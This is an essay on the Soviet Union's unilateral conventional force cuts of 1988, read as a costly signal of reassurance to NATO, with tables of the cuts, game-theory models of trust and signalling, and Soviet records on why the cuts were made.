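# The Soviet Unilateral Force Cuts of 1988 as a Costly Signal of Reassurance, and What an AI Equivalent Might Be

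## What Gorbachev announced in December 1988 and why it mattered

On 7 December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev, the leader of the Soviet Union, told the United Nations General Assembly that his country would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people within two years. It would also pull six tank divisions out of Eastern Europe and disband them. The cuts were unilateral, meaning that no treaty required them and Gorbachev did not ask the United States or its allies for cuts in return.

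In 1988, two military alliances divided Europe. The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) tied the United States and Canada to most of Western Europe. The Warsaw Pact tied the Soviet Union to Poland, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria. The border between the alliances ran through Germany, with a large Soviet army just to the east.

Scholars of international relations study the speech as a case of reassurance, which is action meant to convince a rival that one does not intend to attack or exploit it. Reassurance is hard because the rival has usually heard friendly words before and has reasons to doubt them. Governments that compete over artificial intelligence face a similar problem. The 1988 cuts are easier to study because historians can now read records from both sides.

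### The fear of a tank attack

In March 1988, nine months before the speech, NATO's leaders said in their *Statement issued under the Authority of the Heads of State and Government* that they were most troubled by the Pact's ability to launch a surprise attack and a large-scale offensive, because an aggressor could use it to seize territory. They said this ability required a force already close to the border that could move fast and hit hard, and they counted tanks and artillery among its most decisive parts. They called manpower alone "an imprecise guide to offensive capability".

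West Germany's shape made the worry worse. The country was only 150 miles wide, and much of its population and industry lay near the eastern border, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *WWII memories haunt NATO* in May 1988. An army defending it could not retreat to gain time, so it had to hold close to the border. Yet in peacetime NATO's troops lived well behind their planned positions, because West Germany wanted normal civilian life in its eastern districts. Meanwhile, 19 Soviet divisions, each a formation of very roughly ten thousand soldiers that could fight on its own, already stood in East Germany. The defence therefore depended on whether a group of sometimes quarrelsome governments would agree to mobilise in time.

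Memories of 1940 also mattered, because that year had shown that an attacker with enough tanks in the right place did not need to be stronger overall. In May 1940 the French army and its allies had as many divisions and tanks as the Germans. But the Germans massed seven tank divisions in the Ardennes forest, broke through there and reached the English Channel within days. France surrendered within six weeks.

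In 1988 the Pact had far more tanks than NATO, but the two sides disagreed about how many more. According to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data*, NATO counted 51,500 Pact tanks in Europe against 16,424 of its own, a ratio of about three to one. The Pact's figures were 59,470 against 30,690, or about two to one. The counts differed partly because the two sides had different rules about what to include, such as equipment in storage. The alliances had similar numbers of soldiers. The Christian Science Monitor gave 2.3 million for the Pact and 2.4 million for NATO between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, the area that negotiators used for counting conventional forces.

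Some Western analysts thought the danger was overstated. The CIA had recently discounted an attack from a standing start and expected perhaps two weeks of conspicuous preparation first. Other critics pointed out that half the Pact's tanks in central Europe were pre-1965 designs, and doubted that Polish and Czechoslovak soldiers would fight well for Moscow. Even Western hard-liners had long since stopped arguing that the Soviet leadership meant to invade. They argued instead that a big enough military lead would let it blackmail Western Europe. Soviet intentions were thus already in dispute when Gorbachev spoke, and the dispute mattered mainly because of the tanks.

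### How the INF Treaty raised the stakes

NATO had for decades relied on nuclear weapons, which were cheaper, to make up for its weaker conventional forces. Its strategy of "flexible response" was to meet an attack with conventional forces first, then with nuclear weapons based in Europe, and with the American long-range arsenal only as a last resort. *Why NATO Needs a Conventional Defense*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, argued that the allies never built the army divisions and fighter squadrons that the first step required.

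On 8 December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which both gave up their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017). The encyclopedia entry *INF Treaty* puts the Soviet share at 1,846 and the American share at 846.

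On a simple count of missiles, the West did well out of the INF Treaty. But the American missiles in Western Europe could reach Soviet territory, which made it more believable that a tank attack on West Germany would end in a nuclear war neither side could control. As ratification approached, The Christian Science Monitor summed up the mood by saying that the conventional imbalance looked larger and harder to offset without them. The change was one of degree, since NATO kept other nuclear weapons in Europe and its leaders insisted that deterrence still needed them, but it pushed tanks up the agenda. In *Conventional Force Reductions on German Soil*, Macgregor expected conventional disarmament to "move to the fore" once the medium-range missiles were gone.

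Earlier talks in Vienna on troop cuts in Central Europe had lasted more than 15 years without producing an agreement. The two alliances were now preparing new talks, and NATO's leaders had already said that they would require highly unequal reductions, with tens of thousands of Warsaw Pact weapons removed from Europe. Some of the unilateral cuts Gorbachev announced in New York were therefore ones NATO had expected to bargain for.

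### The terms of the announcement

The full transcript, *Mikhail Gorbachev's Address to the 43rd UN General Assembly 1988*, contains the terms of the cuts. Gorbachev gave three sets of numbers, each for a different area, with the smaller areas inside the larger ones.

- For the Soviet armed forces as a whole, wherever they were, he promised a cut of 500,000 people over two years.
- From East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary he promised to remove 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks. The six tank divisions belonged to this part, and he set 1991 as the date for withdrawing and disbanding them.
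- For those allied countries and the European part of the Soviet Union taken together, he promised a reduction of 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery systems and 800 combat aircraft.

Assault-landing units and units for crossing rivers under fire would also leave the allied countries. The Soviet divisions that stayed would give up many of their tanks and take on an "unambiguously defensive" structure. Gorbachev also promised to reduce forces in Asia substantially and bring home a considerable part of the Soviet troops in Mongolia, but he gave no figures for either.

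The tank figure for Eastern Europe later rose to 5,300 to include Soviet forces in Poland. The correction appears in the U.S. National Intelligence Council's *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* (1989), an October memorandum with a review of each promise.

How much each cut mattered depends on the size of the force it came from. The memorandum and two other American documents from 1989 give the totals. One is the Director of Central Intelligence's *Trends and Developments in Warsaw Pact Theater Forces and Doctrine* (1989), a National Intelligence Estimate, or formal joint judgement of the US intelligence agencies. The other is the House Armed Services Committee's *Status of the Soviet Union's Unilateral Force Reductions* (1989), which members of Congress wrote after visiting Soviet units that August.

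| Area | What Moscow promised to cut | Size of the force | Share | Source of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Soviet forces | 500,000 people | 5.5 million | 9% | Director of Central Intelligence |
| Eastern Europe | 50,000 troops | 565,000 | 9% | House Armed Services Committee |
| Eastern Europe | 5,300 tanks | 10,800 | 49% | House Armed Services Committee |
| Eastern Europe | 6 divisions | 30 | 20% | House Armed Services Committee |
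| Atlantic to the Urals | 240,000 people | 2.4 million | 10% | National Intelligence Council |
| Atlantic to the Urals | 10,000 tanks | 44,000 | 23% | National Intelligence Council |
| Atlantic to the Urals | 8,500 artillery systems | 52,500 | 16% | National Intelligence Council |
| Atlantic to the Urals | 800 combat aircraft | 11,500 | 7% | National Intelligence Council |

Some of these shares depend on the counting rules. The congressional report excludes equipment in storage, so it counts only 37,000 Soviet tanks and 33,000 artillery pieces between the Atlantic and the Urals. By that count, both cuts would be a little over a quarter. The figure for Eastern Europe varies less. By American counts, the Soviet Union was to remove about half its tanks there and fewer than one in ten of its soldiers.

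Soviet officials explained in January 1989 that about 2,000 of those tanks belonged to the six divisions, and that the other 3,300 would come from divisions and other units that were staying. Under the "defensive" restructuring, the remaining divisions would have fewer tanks and more infantry. American analysts counted eight air-assault units and seven assault-crossing units in the Soviet forces in Eastern Europe, and interpreted Gorbachev's promise to withdraw such units as covering all fifteen.

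### Where the 500,000 came from

Only 50,000 of the 500,000 Soviet soldiers to be cut were in Eastern Europe, though many retellings leave the impression that all of them were. By February 1989 Soviet announcements had made the regional split clear, and the Director of Central Intelligence gave it as 240,000 from west of the Urals, 200,000 from the eastern Soviet Union and 60,000 from the south. The first figure includes the 50,000 in Eastern Europe, which leaves 190,000 from the western Soviet Union. The National Intelligence Council thought the southern 60,000 were probably men already coming home from the war in Afghanistan. If so, the end of that war contributed more to the announced total than the withdrawal from Eastern Europe did.

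Even in good sources, the cuts in Eastern Europe are sometimes confused with the wider totals. The National Security Archive (2018), a research institute that publishes declassified records and has one of the fullest collections on the speech, at one point lists the withdrawals from Eastern Europe as 50,000 troops, 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery systems and 800 combat aircraft. Only the troop figure is for Eastern Europe alone, since the others also cover the western Soviet Union. Withdrawing 10,000 tanks from Eastern Europe would have left almost no Soviet armour there. A teaching page of the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media combines the 500,000 figure and the shrinking Soviet presence in Eastern Europe in a single sentence. Readers can't resolve the confusion from the Wilson Center's version of the speech, *Address by Mikhail Gorbachev at the UN General Assembly Session (Excerpts)*,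 because the excerpts end just before the sentence about the 10,000 tanks.

The mistake makes the withdrawal of soldiers from the front line look ten times larger than it was, and it draws attention away from the tanks.

### Why tanks and bridges counted for more than soldiers

In a surprise attack, the attacker has to break through and keep moving before the defender can bring up reserves. Tanks suit this because they combine protection, firepower and speed. Infantry can hold ground and guard supply lines, but a defender with machine guns and artillery can stop it, and soldiers sent home can return by train or aircraft far more easily than a tank division can. Withdrawing 5,000 tanks therefore removed much of the force that would have led an attack, whereas withdrawing 5,000 soldiers from East Germany would have delayed one very little.

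Bridging units were a smaller item, but they mattered for a similar reason. A retreating army blows up bridges behind it, so advancing tanks have to stop at a river unless they have their own crossing equipment. Assault-landing troops help an advance by seizing points behind the defender's lines. An army that intends to stay where it is has much less use for either. For this reason, *Serious Move on Military Gridlock*, a Los Angeles Times editorial published just after the speech, singled out bridging equipment as the kind of force "most suggestive of an offensive potential".

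US intelligence agencies estimated how much extra warning of an attack the cuts would provide. In February 1989 they judged that Soviet forces in Central Europe needed at least two to three weeks to prepare for a sustained offensive. After the tank cut they would need longer, because the bulk of two "fronts" (the Soviet term for army groups) would first have to move forward from the Soviet Union. By September the agencies expected to be able to give four to five weeks' warning of the most likely form of attack. The Director of Central Intelligence estimated that the completed cuts would add about two more weeks, provided NATO did not weaken its own forces in the meantime. The National Intelligence Council judged that even a large addition of well-equipped infantry would not fully replace the lost striking power.

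The cuts reduced the chance of a sudden attack, the danger NATO's leaders had put first in March, but with full mobilisation the Soviet army could still have mounted a large offensive. By NATO's own count, the Pact would have 41,500 tanks left after losing 10,000, against NATO's 16,424, or about five to two. NATO's *Statement issued by the North Atlantic Council on Conventional Arms Control* (1988), released two days after the speech, repeated that the imbalance remained at the core of Europe's security concerns.

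### Words, deeds and the security dilemma

Gorbachev made another promise in the same speech, one he could make without giving anything up. "Freedom of choice is a universal principle and there should be no exceptions," he told the Assembly, meaning that every people should be able to choose its own social and political system. He named no country, but he said the principle applied to socialist as well as capitalist systems, and his listeners could infer that this included Eastern Europe. Soviet troops had invaded Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and NATO's leaders had written in March that the Soviet army in Eastern Europe served "a political as well as a military function". The tanks that threatened West Germany also helped keep the communist governments of Eastern Europe in power.

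On its own, a sentence like this is what theorists call cheap talk. It requires no sacrifice from the speaker, so a state with bad intentions could say it as easily as one with good intentions. NATO officials had made much the same point in May, before Gorbachev said it. They told The Christian Science Monitor that his talk of interdependence was fine, but that they would feel safer once he had turned it into less threatening deployments on West Germany's border.

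Their caution came from the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe, even when the first state is sincere about its defensive aims. Moscow could describe its divisions in East Germany as protection against another invasion from the west, but from the other side of the border they looked like the first wave of an attack. Likewise, NATO's leaders wrote that they neither had nor wanted the ability to launch a surprise attack, yet the US intelligence agencies believed that the Soviet leadership saw that ability in NATO's forces and wanted to reduce it.

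One possible solution is a costly signal, an act that would hurt a state with hostile aims more than a state without them. A rival can't learn which kind of state it faces from a sacrifice that would hurt both equally. The tank cut comes reasonably close to this definition. A Soviet Union planning a sudden attack would have been giving up its best means of carrying one out, while one that wanted only to defend itself was giving up much less, since the National Intelligence Council thought the remaining forces could still hold off NATO until reinforcements arrived. NATO could learn far less from the cut of 200,000 people in the eastern Soviet Union, because few of them would have led an attack on West Germany.

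Gorbachev seems to have seen the distinction, since he introduced the cuts as a demonstration "not only in words, but in deeds", though he also had economic reasons for them. The value of the cuts as a signal also depended on how quickly and cheaply Moscow could undo them. The House Armed Services Committee pointed out that moving tanks back from the border gives the other side more warning but leaves a fully mobilised army as strong as before. Destroying the tanks reduces the army's strength in a way that is hard to reverse quickly. Gorbachev told the General Assembly that he would disband the six divisions, but not what would happen to the tanks.

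## Theory: when a cut in arms reveals a state's intentions

NATO could watch Soviet tanks leave Germany but had to infer the motives of the leaders who had ordered them out. Political scientists use game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, to work out how much a rival should learn from an act like this. Their models are very simple, and are useful mainly because anyone using them must state a guess about what a hostile Soviet leader would have done in Gorbachev's place.

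### The trust game

In the basic model, two states each choose whether to cooperate or defect without first seeing the other's choice. Cooperating might mean cutting arms, and defecting might mean keeping them in the hope of an advantage. Each state is either security-seeking or greedy. A security-seeking state prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting its rival, and a greedy state prefers the opposite. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, assign numbers to these preferences, with higher numbers for better outcomes.

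| Outcome for the state | Security-seeking | Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Both states cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects and its rival cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both states defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates and its rival defects | −1 | −1 |

A greedy state does better by defecting whatever its rival does, since it gets 2 rather than 1 if the rival cooperates and 0 rather than −1 if the rival defects. A security-seeking state does better by matching its rival. If two security-seeking states knew each other's type, they could both cooperate and get 2 each.

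But each state knows only its own type. In this literature, "trust" means the probability, p, that a state assigns to its rival being security-seeking. Suppose that security-seeking rivals cooperate and greedy ones defect. A security-seeking state that cooperates then gets 2 with probability p and −1 otherwise, for an average of 3p − 1. If it defects, it gets p on average. Cooperating is better only when p is above 0.5. At a trust of 0.2, cooperating is worth −0.4 and defecting is worth 0.2, so the state defects, even though its rival may also be security-seeking.

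Cooperation can fail even when one side trusts the other. Suppose a security-seeking Soviet leadership is 90% sure that NATO is security-seeking too, but knows that NATO sees only a 20% chance that Moscow is. It can expect NATO to keep its arms out of fear, so it keeps its own. Each side then sees the other act as a greedy state would, and neither finds out that the fear was mistaken.

### Why the first step has to be the right size

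The political scientist Andrew Kydd's central result in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. He developed the idea in a 2005 book. In his model, the states play the trust game twice, and the stakes can differ between rounds. The first round might be about a limited troop cut and the second about a far-reaching arms treaty. Each state sees what the other did in the first round before choosing in the second.

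If the first step is too small, a greedy state will take it too, because it gives up little by doing so and may lull its rival into cooperating later, when there is more to gain from cheating. If the first step is too large, even a security-seeking state will refuse, because it would lose too much if its rival turned out to be greedy. In a range between these extremes, only security-seeking states will take the step, so taking it shows that a state is security-seeking.

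The payoffs above are enough to find that range. Suppose each state's trust in the other is 0.2, and each treats cooperation in the first round as proof of good intentions. The size of the first step is its stakes as a fraction of the stakes in the second round, here 0.5.

A greedy state that defects at once has a 0.2 chance of exploiting a security-seeking rival. Success would be worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the state gets 0.2 on average. If it cooperates first, it gets an average of 0.5 × (0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1) = −0.3 in the first round. In the second round it has a 0.2 chance of exploiting a rival it has fooled, which is worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 on average. The total is 0.1, which is less than 0.2, so the state prefers to defect at once.

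For a security-seeking state, cooperating gives 0.5 × (0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1) = −0.2 in the first round and a 0.2 chance of mutual cooperation in the second, which adds 0.4. The total is 0.2, compared with 0.1 from defecting, so the state cooperates. The same calculation gives different results for a smaller and a larger step.

| Size of first step | Security-seeking: cooperate / defect | Greedy: cooperate / defect | Who wants to take the step |
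|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.28 / 0.06 | 0.22 / 0.12 | Both types |
| 0.5 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.20 | Only the security-seeking state |
| 0.8 | 0.08 / 0.16 | −0.08 / 0.32 | Neither type |

With these payoffs, a security-seeking state will take a step of any size between 0.4 and about 0.67, and a greedy state will not. Such a range exists however low trust is. Both types lose the same amount when a rival exploits them, but only the greedy state gives up something it wanted by not exploiting its rival. Security-seeking states can therefore reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with", as Kydd writes in a passage that Yoder and Haynes quote.

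But lower trust requires a smaller first step and leaves less room for error. At a trust of 0.1 the step must lie between 0.20 and 0.25, and at 0.05 between 0.10 and about 0.11. Probably no government could measure a tank withdrawal against a future treaty that precisely. Offensive realists, who think that states must assume the worst about each other, call this a "Goldilocks problem" and argue that the right conditions rarely or never occur. Yoder and Haynes reject this argument for rational states, because such states could not ignore a signal that only one type of state would send. They leave open whether the argument describes how real leaders think, and in their own laboratory test the signal had a weaker effect than Kydd's model predicts.

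### How far one cut should move a rival's belief

If every sincere government would make a first cut and no hostile one would, a single cut makes the rival certain that the government is sincere. In real cases, some sincere governments would not dare to cut and some hostile ones would cut anyway. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, covers these cases too.

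Suppose that before the speech a NATO government gives Moscow a 0.2 chance of being security-seeking. It thinks that a security-seeking Soviet Union would make the cut with probability 0.6 and a greedy one with probability 0.1. These numbers are only an illustration. Now imagine 100 possible Soviet leaderships that fit what NATO knows. Twenty are security-seeking, and 12 of those make the cut. Eighty are greedy, and 8 of those make it. Of the 20 leaderships that cut, 12 are security-seeking, so NATO's belief should rise to 0.6. As a formula:

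(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6

Next suppose the Soviet economy is in such trouble that even a greedy leadership would make the cut with probability 0.5, to save money. Now 40 of the 80 greedy leaderships cut, as do the same 12 security-seeking ones. NATO's belief should rise only to 12 out of 52, or about 0.23, so it learns almost nothing from the same speech and the same cut in tanks.

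The strength of the evidence depends on how much likelier one type is to make the cut than the other, which is six times in the first case and 1.2 times in the second. The size of the sacrifice does not appear in the formula. This is why Gorbachev's economic motives matter so much to the argument about 1988. If a hostile leader in his position would have needed the savings just as badly, NATO could have been right to learn little from the cut, even if Gorbachev was entirely sincere.

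### Believing the leader but not the state

So far the example has treated the Soviet Union and its leader as a single actor, but NATO had to plan for years in which someone else might be in charge. Suppose NATO has reached the 0.6 probability that Gorbachev is security-seeking, but gives him only an even chance of still being in power in those years. The chance that NATO will then face a security-seeking Gorbachev is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

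That figure is a little too low, because it assumes every possible successor is greedy. If a successor has the original 0.2 chance of being security-seeking, the figure rises to 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. In the trust game above, a security-seeking state cooperates only if its trust is above 0.5. NATO could therefore think Gorbachev was probably sincere and still be right not to cooperate. On these numbers, it should cooperate only if it thinks he has more than a 75% chance of staying in power.

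By contrast, Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, studied nine Soviet attempts at reassurance during the Cold War and concluded that cost alone does not explain which ones American policymakers believed. In Bowen's account, policymakers looked for leaders who risked their own political position, for instance by opposing the military. But a leader who takes such risks is also more likely to lose power. Suppose the risk raises NATO's confidence in him from 0.6 to 0.9 but cuts his chance of staying in power from 0.75 to 0.4. By the same method, the chance that NATO later faces a security-seeking Soviet Union falls slightly, from 0.5 to 0.48, even though NATO trusts the leader much more.

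Cuts to an army outlast the leader who made them. If Gorbachev's successor had wanted to attack, he would first have had to replace the missing tanks, whatever NATO had believed about Gorbachev. Physical cuts can therefore make a rival safer even when they do not reveal the state's intentions.

### Sunk costs and tied hands

The timing of the cost matters as well as its size. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands by making a commitment that will hurt them later if they break it, typically because people at home will punish them for backing down.

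*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two kinds of costly signal to sunk costs and tied hands. With installment costs, the sender commits itself to fixed costs that fall due in the future. With reducible costs, it pays now and can recover some of the cost later by keeping its word. In one of the paper's examples, Washington announces an American nuclear base in an allied country. The cost is an installment cost at first, because Washington has promised to spend the money but hasn't spent any yet. It becomes a sunk cost when construction begins.

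The 1988 cuts changed in the same way. When Gorbachev announced them on 7 December, every tank was still in place. He had promised a set of installments due over roughly two years, and he could have stopped the cuts at any point. The public setting tied his hands a little, since going back on a promise to the General Assembly would have embarrassed him. But Fearon had domestic audiences in mind, and the Soviet officers with most reason to punish Gorbachev were more likely to do so for keeping this promise than for breaking it. The cost became sunk only as the Soviets disbanded divisions and sent tanks to be destroyed. Bowen classes conventional troop reductions as sinking costs and strategic arms control as tying hands. That classification fits the completed withdrawal better than the speech. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) of November 1990, which set binding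 and inspected limits, was much closer to tying hands.

Even the completed cuts were an unusual kind of sunk cost. Mobilising an army costs money, but shrinking one eventually saves it. Fearon also defined sunk costs as ones that leave fighting just as attractive as before, but losing half the tanks made an attack on West Germany less attractive. Still, if a greedy Soviet Union had no plans for a surprise attack soon, or thought it could get the tanks back, it would have given up little by making the cut.

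### Osgood's rules for a series of small steps

Long before these models, the psychologist Charles Osgood worked out a practical method for two hostile states that could not agree on a treaty. He called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side takes a small conciliatory step and invites the other to respond. If the other side does, the first takes a somewhat larger step. Osgood described this as "an arms race in reverse" in his 1962 book on the subject, quoted in the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987).

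Osgood (1983), in *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*, gave ten rules for the side that starts. In short, it should:

1. keep enough nuclear weapons to retaliate against a nuclear attack;
2. keep enough conventional forces to meet a conventional attack, and begin in the regions where tension is lowest;
3. take bigger risks only as the rival responds;
4. vary the kind of step and the place;
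5. make its peaceful purpose plain and avoid mixing in threats;
6. announce each step in advance, as part of a deliberate policy;
7. invite the rival to respond, without dictating how;
8. carry out each announced step on schedule, whatever the rival does;
9. keep going for a considerable time, even with no response;
10. choose steps that are unambiguous and easy to verify.

The first four rules, which were partly a later addition, protect the side that starts. Bidgood, who has proposed using GRIT to restart nuclear talks between the United States and Russia, notes that Osgood's ten-point version put much more weight on safety in case the rival cheats.

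Osgood's main historical example was the summer of 1963. On 10 June, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere unless another country did. Five days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said he had ordered a halt to strategic bomber production, and both sides then took further steps. Osgood counted this as a success for GRIT, though the Clinton St. Quarterly reported that Kennedy's national security adviser said he had not heard of the strategy until long afterwards.

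Gorbachev followed some of the rules by giving advance notice and a timetable, and by not making the cuts depend on a response. He departed from others by making the most important withdrawals from Germany, the tensest region, and by not asking NATO for cuts in return. The announcement was also a large step, and Osgood had warned against opening with one because a rival might take a large, sudden concession for a lack of confidence and become more aggressive. It is debatable whether the December cuts count as an opening, since they came a year after the INF Treaty. Scholars disagree about whether GRIT describes Gorbachev's policy at all, and RAND's *Gorbachev and GRIT* questions whether it worked for him.

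Osgood and the signalling theorists disagree more deeply about what small steps can achieve. Osgood compared them to steady pounding on a nail, and Bayes' rule gives him some support. If a first cut raises belief from 0.2 to 0.6, a second that is just as informative raises it to 0.9. But the second cut is just as informative only if the two don't share an innocent or cynical explanation. A greedy state that needs to save money will make both cuts, and a greedy state that is playing for time will make any number of cuts that sacrifice little. Bidgood reports a version of this objection from Wheeler, that nothing in GRIT ensures a state which behaves well over small stakes will do the same over large ones.

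Reciprocity, which is central to GRIT, can also make concessions weaker evidence of good intentions. *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* presents a model in which a state that reliably rewards cooperation gives hostile rivals a strong reason to cooperate. Their behaviour improves in the short run, but it reveals less about their intentions. A less responsive state learns more from each concession but misses some cooperation it could have had. A concession is therefore more convincing when the state making it expects little reward, and NATO should have been less impressed by the 1988 tank cut if Moscow expected large rewards for it.

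### When a step's value depends on the rival's reply

In a recent extension of the trust game, the payoff from the first step can depend to varying degrees on what the rival does. Payoff independence, written β, measures this on a scale from 0 to 1. When β is 0, the step is like an arms cut in the basic game, and its value depends entirely on whether the rival also cooperates. When β is 1, a state receives the same payoff from its choice whatever the rival does.

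The extension uses a scale on which mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. A state that cooperates while its rival defects loses k, and a security-seeking state that exploits its rival gets L. In the main example k is 0.9 and L is −0.1, so a security-seeking state slightly prefers mutual defection to exploiting its rival.

Now take the worst case, in which a security-seeking state is certain that its rival will defect. If it cooperates, the independent part of its payoff is β × 1 and the dependent part is (1 − β) × (−k). If it defects, the independent part is β × L and the dependent part is 0. Cooperating is better when β − (1 − β)k is greater than βL, and rearranging this gives the threshold:

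β > k / (1 + k − L) = 0.9 / (1 + 0.9 + 0.1) = 0.45

Above 0.45, a security-seeking state takes the step even if it has no trust in its rival, because the step is worth taking for its own sake and the state can accept the loss if the rival takes advantage. The upper limit on the size of the step also disappears, so a state can make a large gesture of this kind without first working up to it, which it cannot do with an ordinary arms cut in Kydd's model.

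Many domestic reforms have high independence. If a government wants a freer press or fewer political prisoners, it gets most of the benefit whatever foreign powers do. Arms cuts have low independence because the value of having fewer tanks depends heavily on whether the other side also cuts, stays as it is, or attacks. The threshold is probably higher for arms cuts too, because a state that is exploited could lose a war. If k is 3 instead of 0.9, the threshold rises to 0.73, and if k is 9, it rises to 0.89. On this theory, rivals who deeply distrust each other should find it easier to begin with domestic reform than with disarmament. Some scholars also see this order in Gorbachev's career.

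However, domestic reforms are weaker evidence in another way. Cutting tanks directly reduces a state's ability to attack, while a freer press is evidence about foreign policy only if governments that want one also tend to want peace abroad. That link is weak and depends on the countries involved.

The 1988 cuts probably depended less on the other side's response than most arms cuts do. They promised savings whatever NATO did, and by American estimates they left enough forces for defence. The savings made it easier for a sincere leader to go first, but they also made the move less convincing, because a greedy leadership would have wanted them too. Independence from the other side's response is useful for reassurance when it comes from benefits that only a security-seeking state would value.

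One result from the extension fits 1988 better than the basic game, in which both states cut at the same time. A state may take the first step knowing that its rival will not reciprocate at first. Whatever its type, the rival waits in the first round and cooperates in the second only if the first state has already cooperated. This requires that the first state have a fairly independent step to take and at least moderate trust in its rival. By this reasoning, NATO's caution in the months after a Soviet concession would not by itself show that the concession had failed.

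### What the two sides have to agree on

All these models assume that both states know what a cut would cost each type, but in practice they may not. Suppose Gorbachev believed that only one greedy leadership in ten would give up half its tanks in Eastern Europe, while NATO thought that half of such leaderships would, because many of the tanks were old and the economy needed the money. He would expect NATO's belief that the Soviet Union was security-seeking to rise to 0.6, but it would rise only to 0.23. He might then mistake NATO's cool response for hostility, when it came only from a different estimate of the cost. Yoder and Haynes draw a related distinction between signals that are objectively credible, because security-seeking states are more likely to send them, and signals that policymakers find credible.

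The sender can narrow this gap by choosing what to give up. If it removes its oldest tanks first, a rival can reasonably conclude that it is giving up little. Removing modern tanks and bridging equipment would clearly deprive a greedy state of something it wants. Secrecy makes this harder, because a rival that does not know how many modern tanks the sender has cannot tell how much of a loss their removal is.

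The models also assume that each state can see what the other has done and that the first step is not reversed. In *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Bidgood and Revill (2026) identify weaknesses in unilateral measures on both points. Such measures usually come without agreed verification, so the rival has to rely on its own satellites and other intelligence. The flexibility that lets a government act quickly also lets it reverse the measure later. They advise governments that want a response to choose steps that are costly and difficult to reverse.

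How easily a state can reverse a cut affects what the cut reveals about its intentions, as well as the military balance. If a greedy state can bring its tanks back within a few months, it gives up little by removing them, so it is more likely to make the cut. If that probability rises from 0.1 to 0.3 in the original example and everything else stays the same, NATO's belief after the cut is about 0.33 instead of 0.6, even though Moscow has not tried to bring the tanks back.

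## Soviet records: why the cuts were made and what they cost

In the trust game, NATO has to guess how likely a hostile Soviet leadership would have been to make the same cuts. Historians can make a better estimate because they can read some of what Soviet leaders told each other in private. But most of these papers come from one side of the argument. Anatoly Chernyaev, Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, took the notes at the key meetings, and he strongly favoured the cuts. Savranskaya and Blanton point out in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that the archives of the General Staff, which planned for war, are still closed. Much of what historians know about the generals' objections therefore comes from people who disagreed with them.

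### How a mutual plan became unilateral

The 500,000 figure was originally part of a plan for cuts by both NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Gorbachev proposed the plan when President Reagan visited Moscow in May 1988, the Los Angeles Times reported in *The Moscow Summit*. Georgy Arbatov, director of the Soviet institute for the study of the United States and Canada, described it in a June memorandum to Gorbachev, *About the Results of the Moscow Summit* (National Security Archive). The two sides would exchange data on their forces, let inspectors check it, remove the imbalances and reduce troops by half a million.

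Arbatov also thought it was a good moment for a unilateral step, but the one he had in mind would have sacrificed much less. Moscow could get rid of "the old stuff" among its tanks and say that it was doing so in anticipation of a treaty. It could do the same with surplus bridging equipment and, to some extent, artillery. He reasoned that the Soviet Union would have to give these up anyway once the West accepted the plan. A greedy leadership could have made this gesture as easily as a security-seeking one.

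Over the summer, the Soviet leaders lost hope of signing a treaty with Reagan to halve long-range nuclear weapons. Western experts had told Arbatov that an agreement on conventional forces was at least three or four years away. In September Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, advised Gorbachev to meet the next American president before the inauguration, and suggested a United Nations speech as the occasion. According to the National Security Archive, the Soviet leaders felt they needed something more radical to make quick progress with the new administration.

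By 31 October the cuts had become unilateral. Gorbachev met five advisers that day to plan the speech, according to notes in the National Security Archive's *Conference with advisers* (1988). He told them to name the reductions "that we are going to make unilaterally". He wanted the speech to be "Fulton in reverse", after the Missouri town where Winston Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech in 1946. He said the West would believe only real and clearly visible steps. When Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, asked whether it was time to leave Hungary, Gorbachev preferred to reduce the numbers first. He thought Khrushchev's military reforms had been well meant but badly carried out.

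On 3 November Gorbachev took the idea to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, after it had finished its planned business. Chernyaev (1988) wrote in his diary that he was "clearly nervous". Gorbachev gave several reasons for a cut:

- The army took the best scientists, factories and young people, and perestroika, his programme of economic and political reform, could not succeed without them.
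- The Soviet Union called its military doctrine defensive, but nobody in the West could believe this while tank and bridging units stood in East Germany.
- If Hungary's troubles grew worse, Soviet troops might be driven out instead of leaving by choice.
- The announcement would make a great impression abroad.

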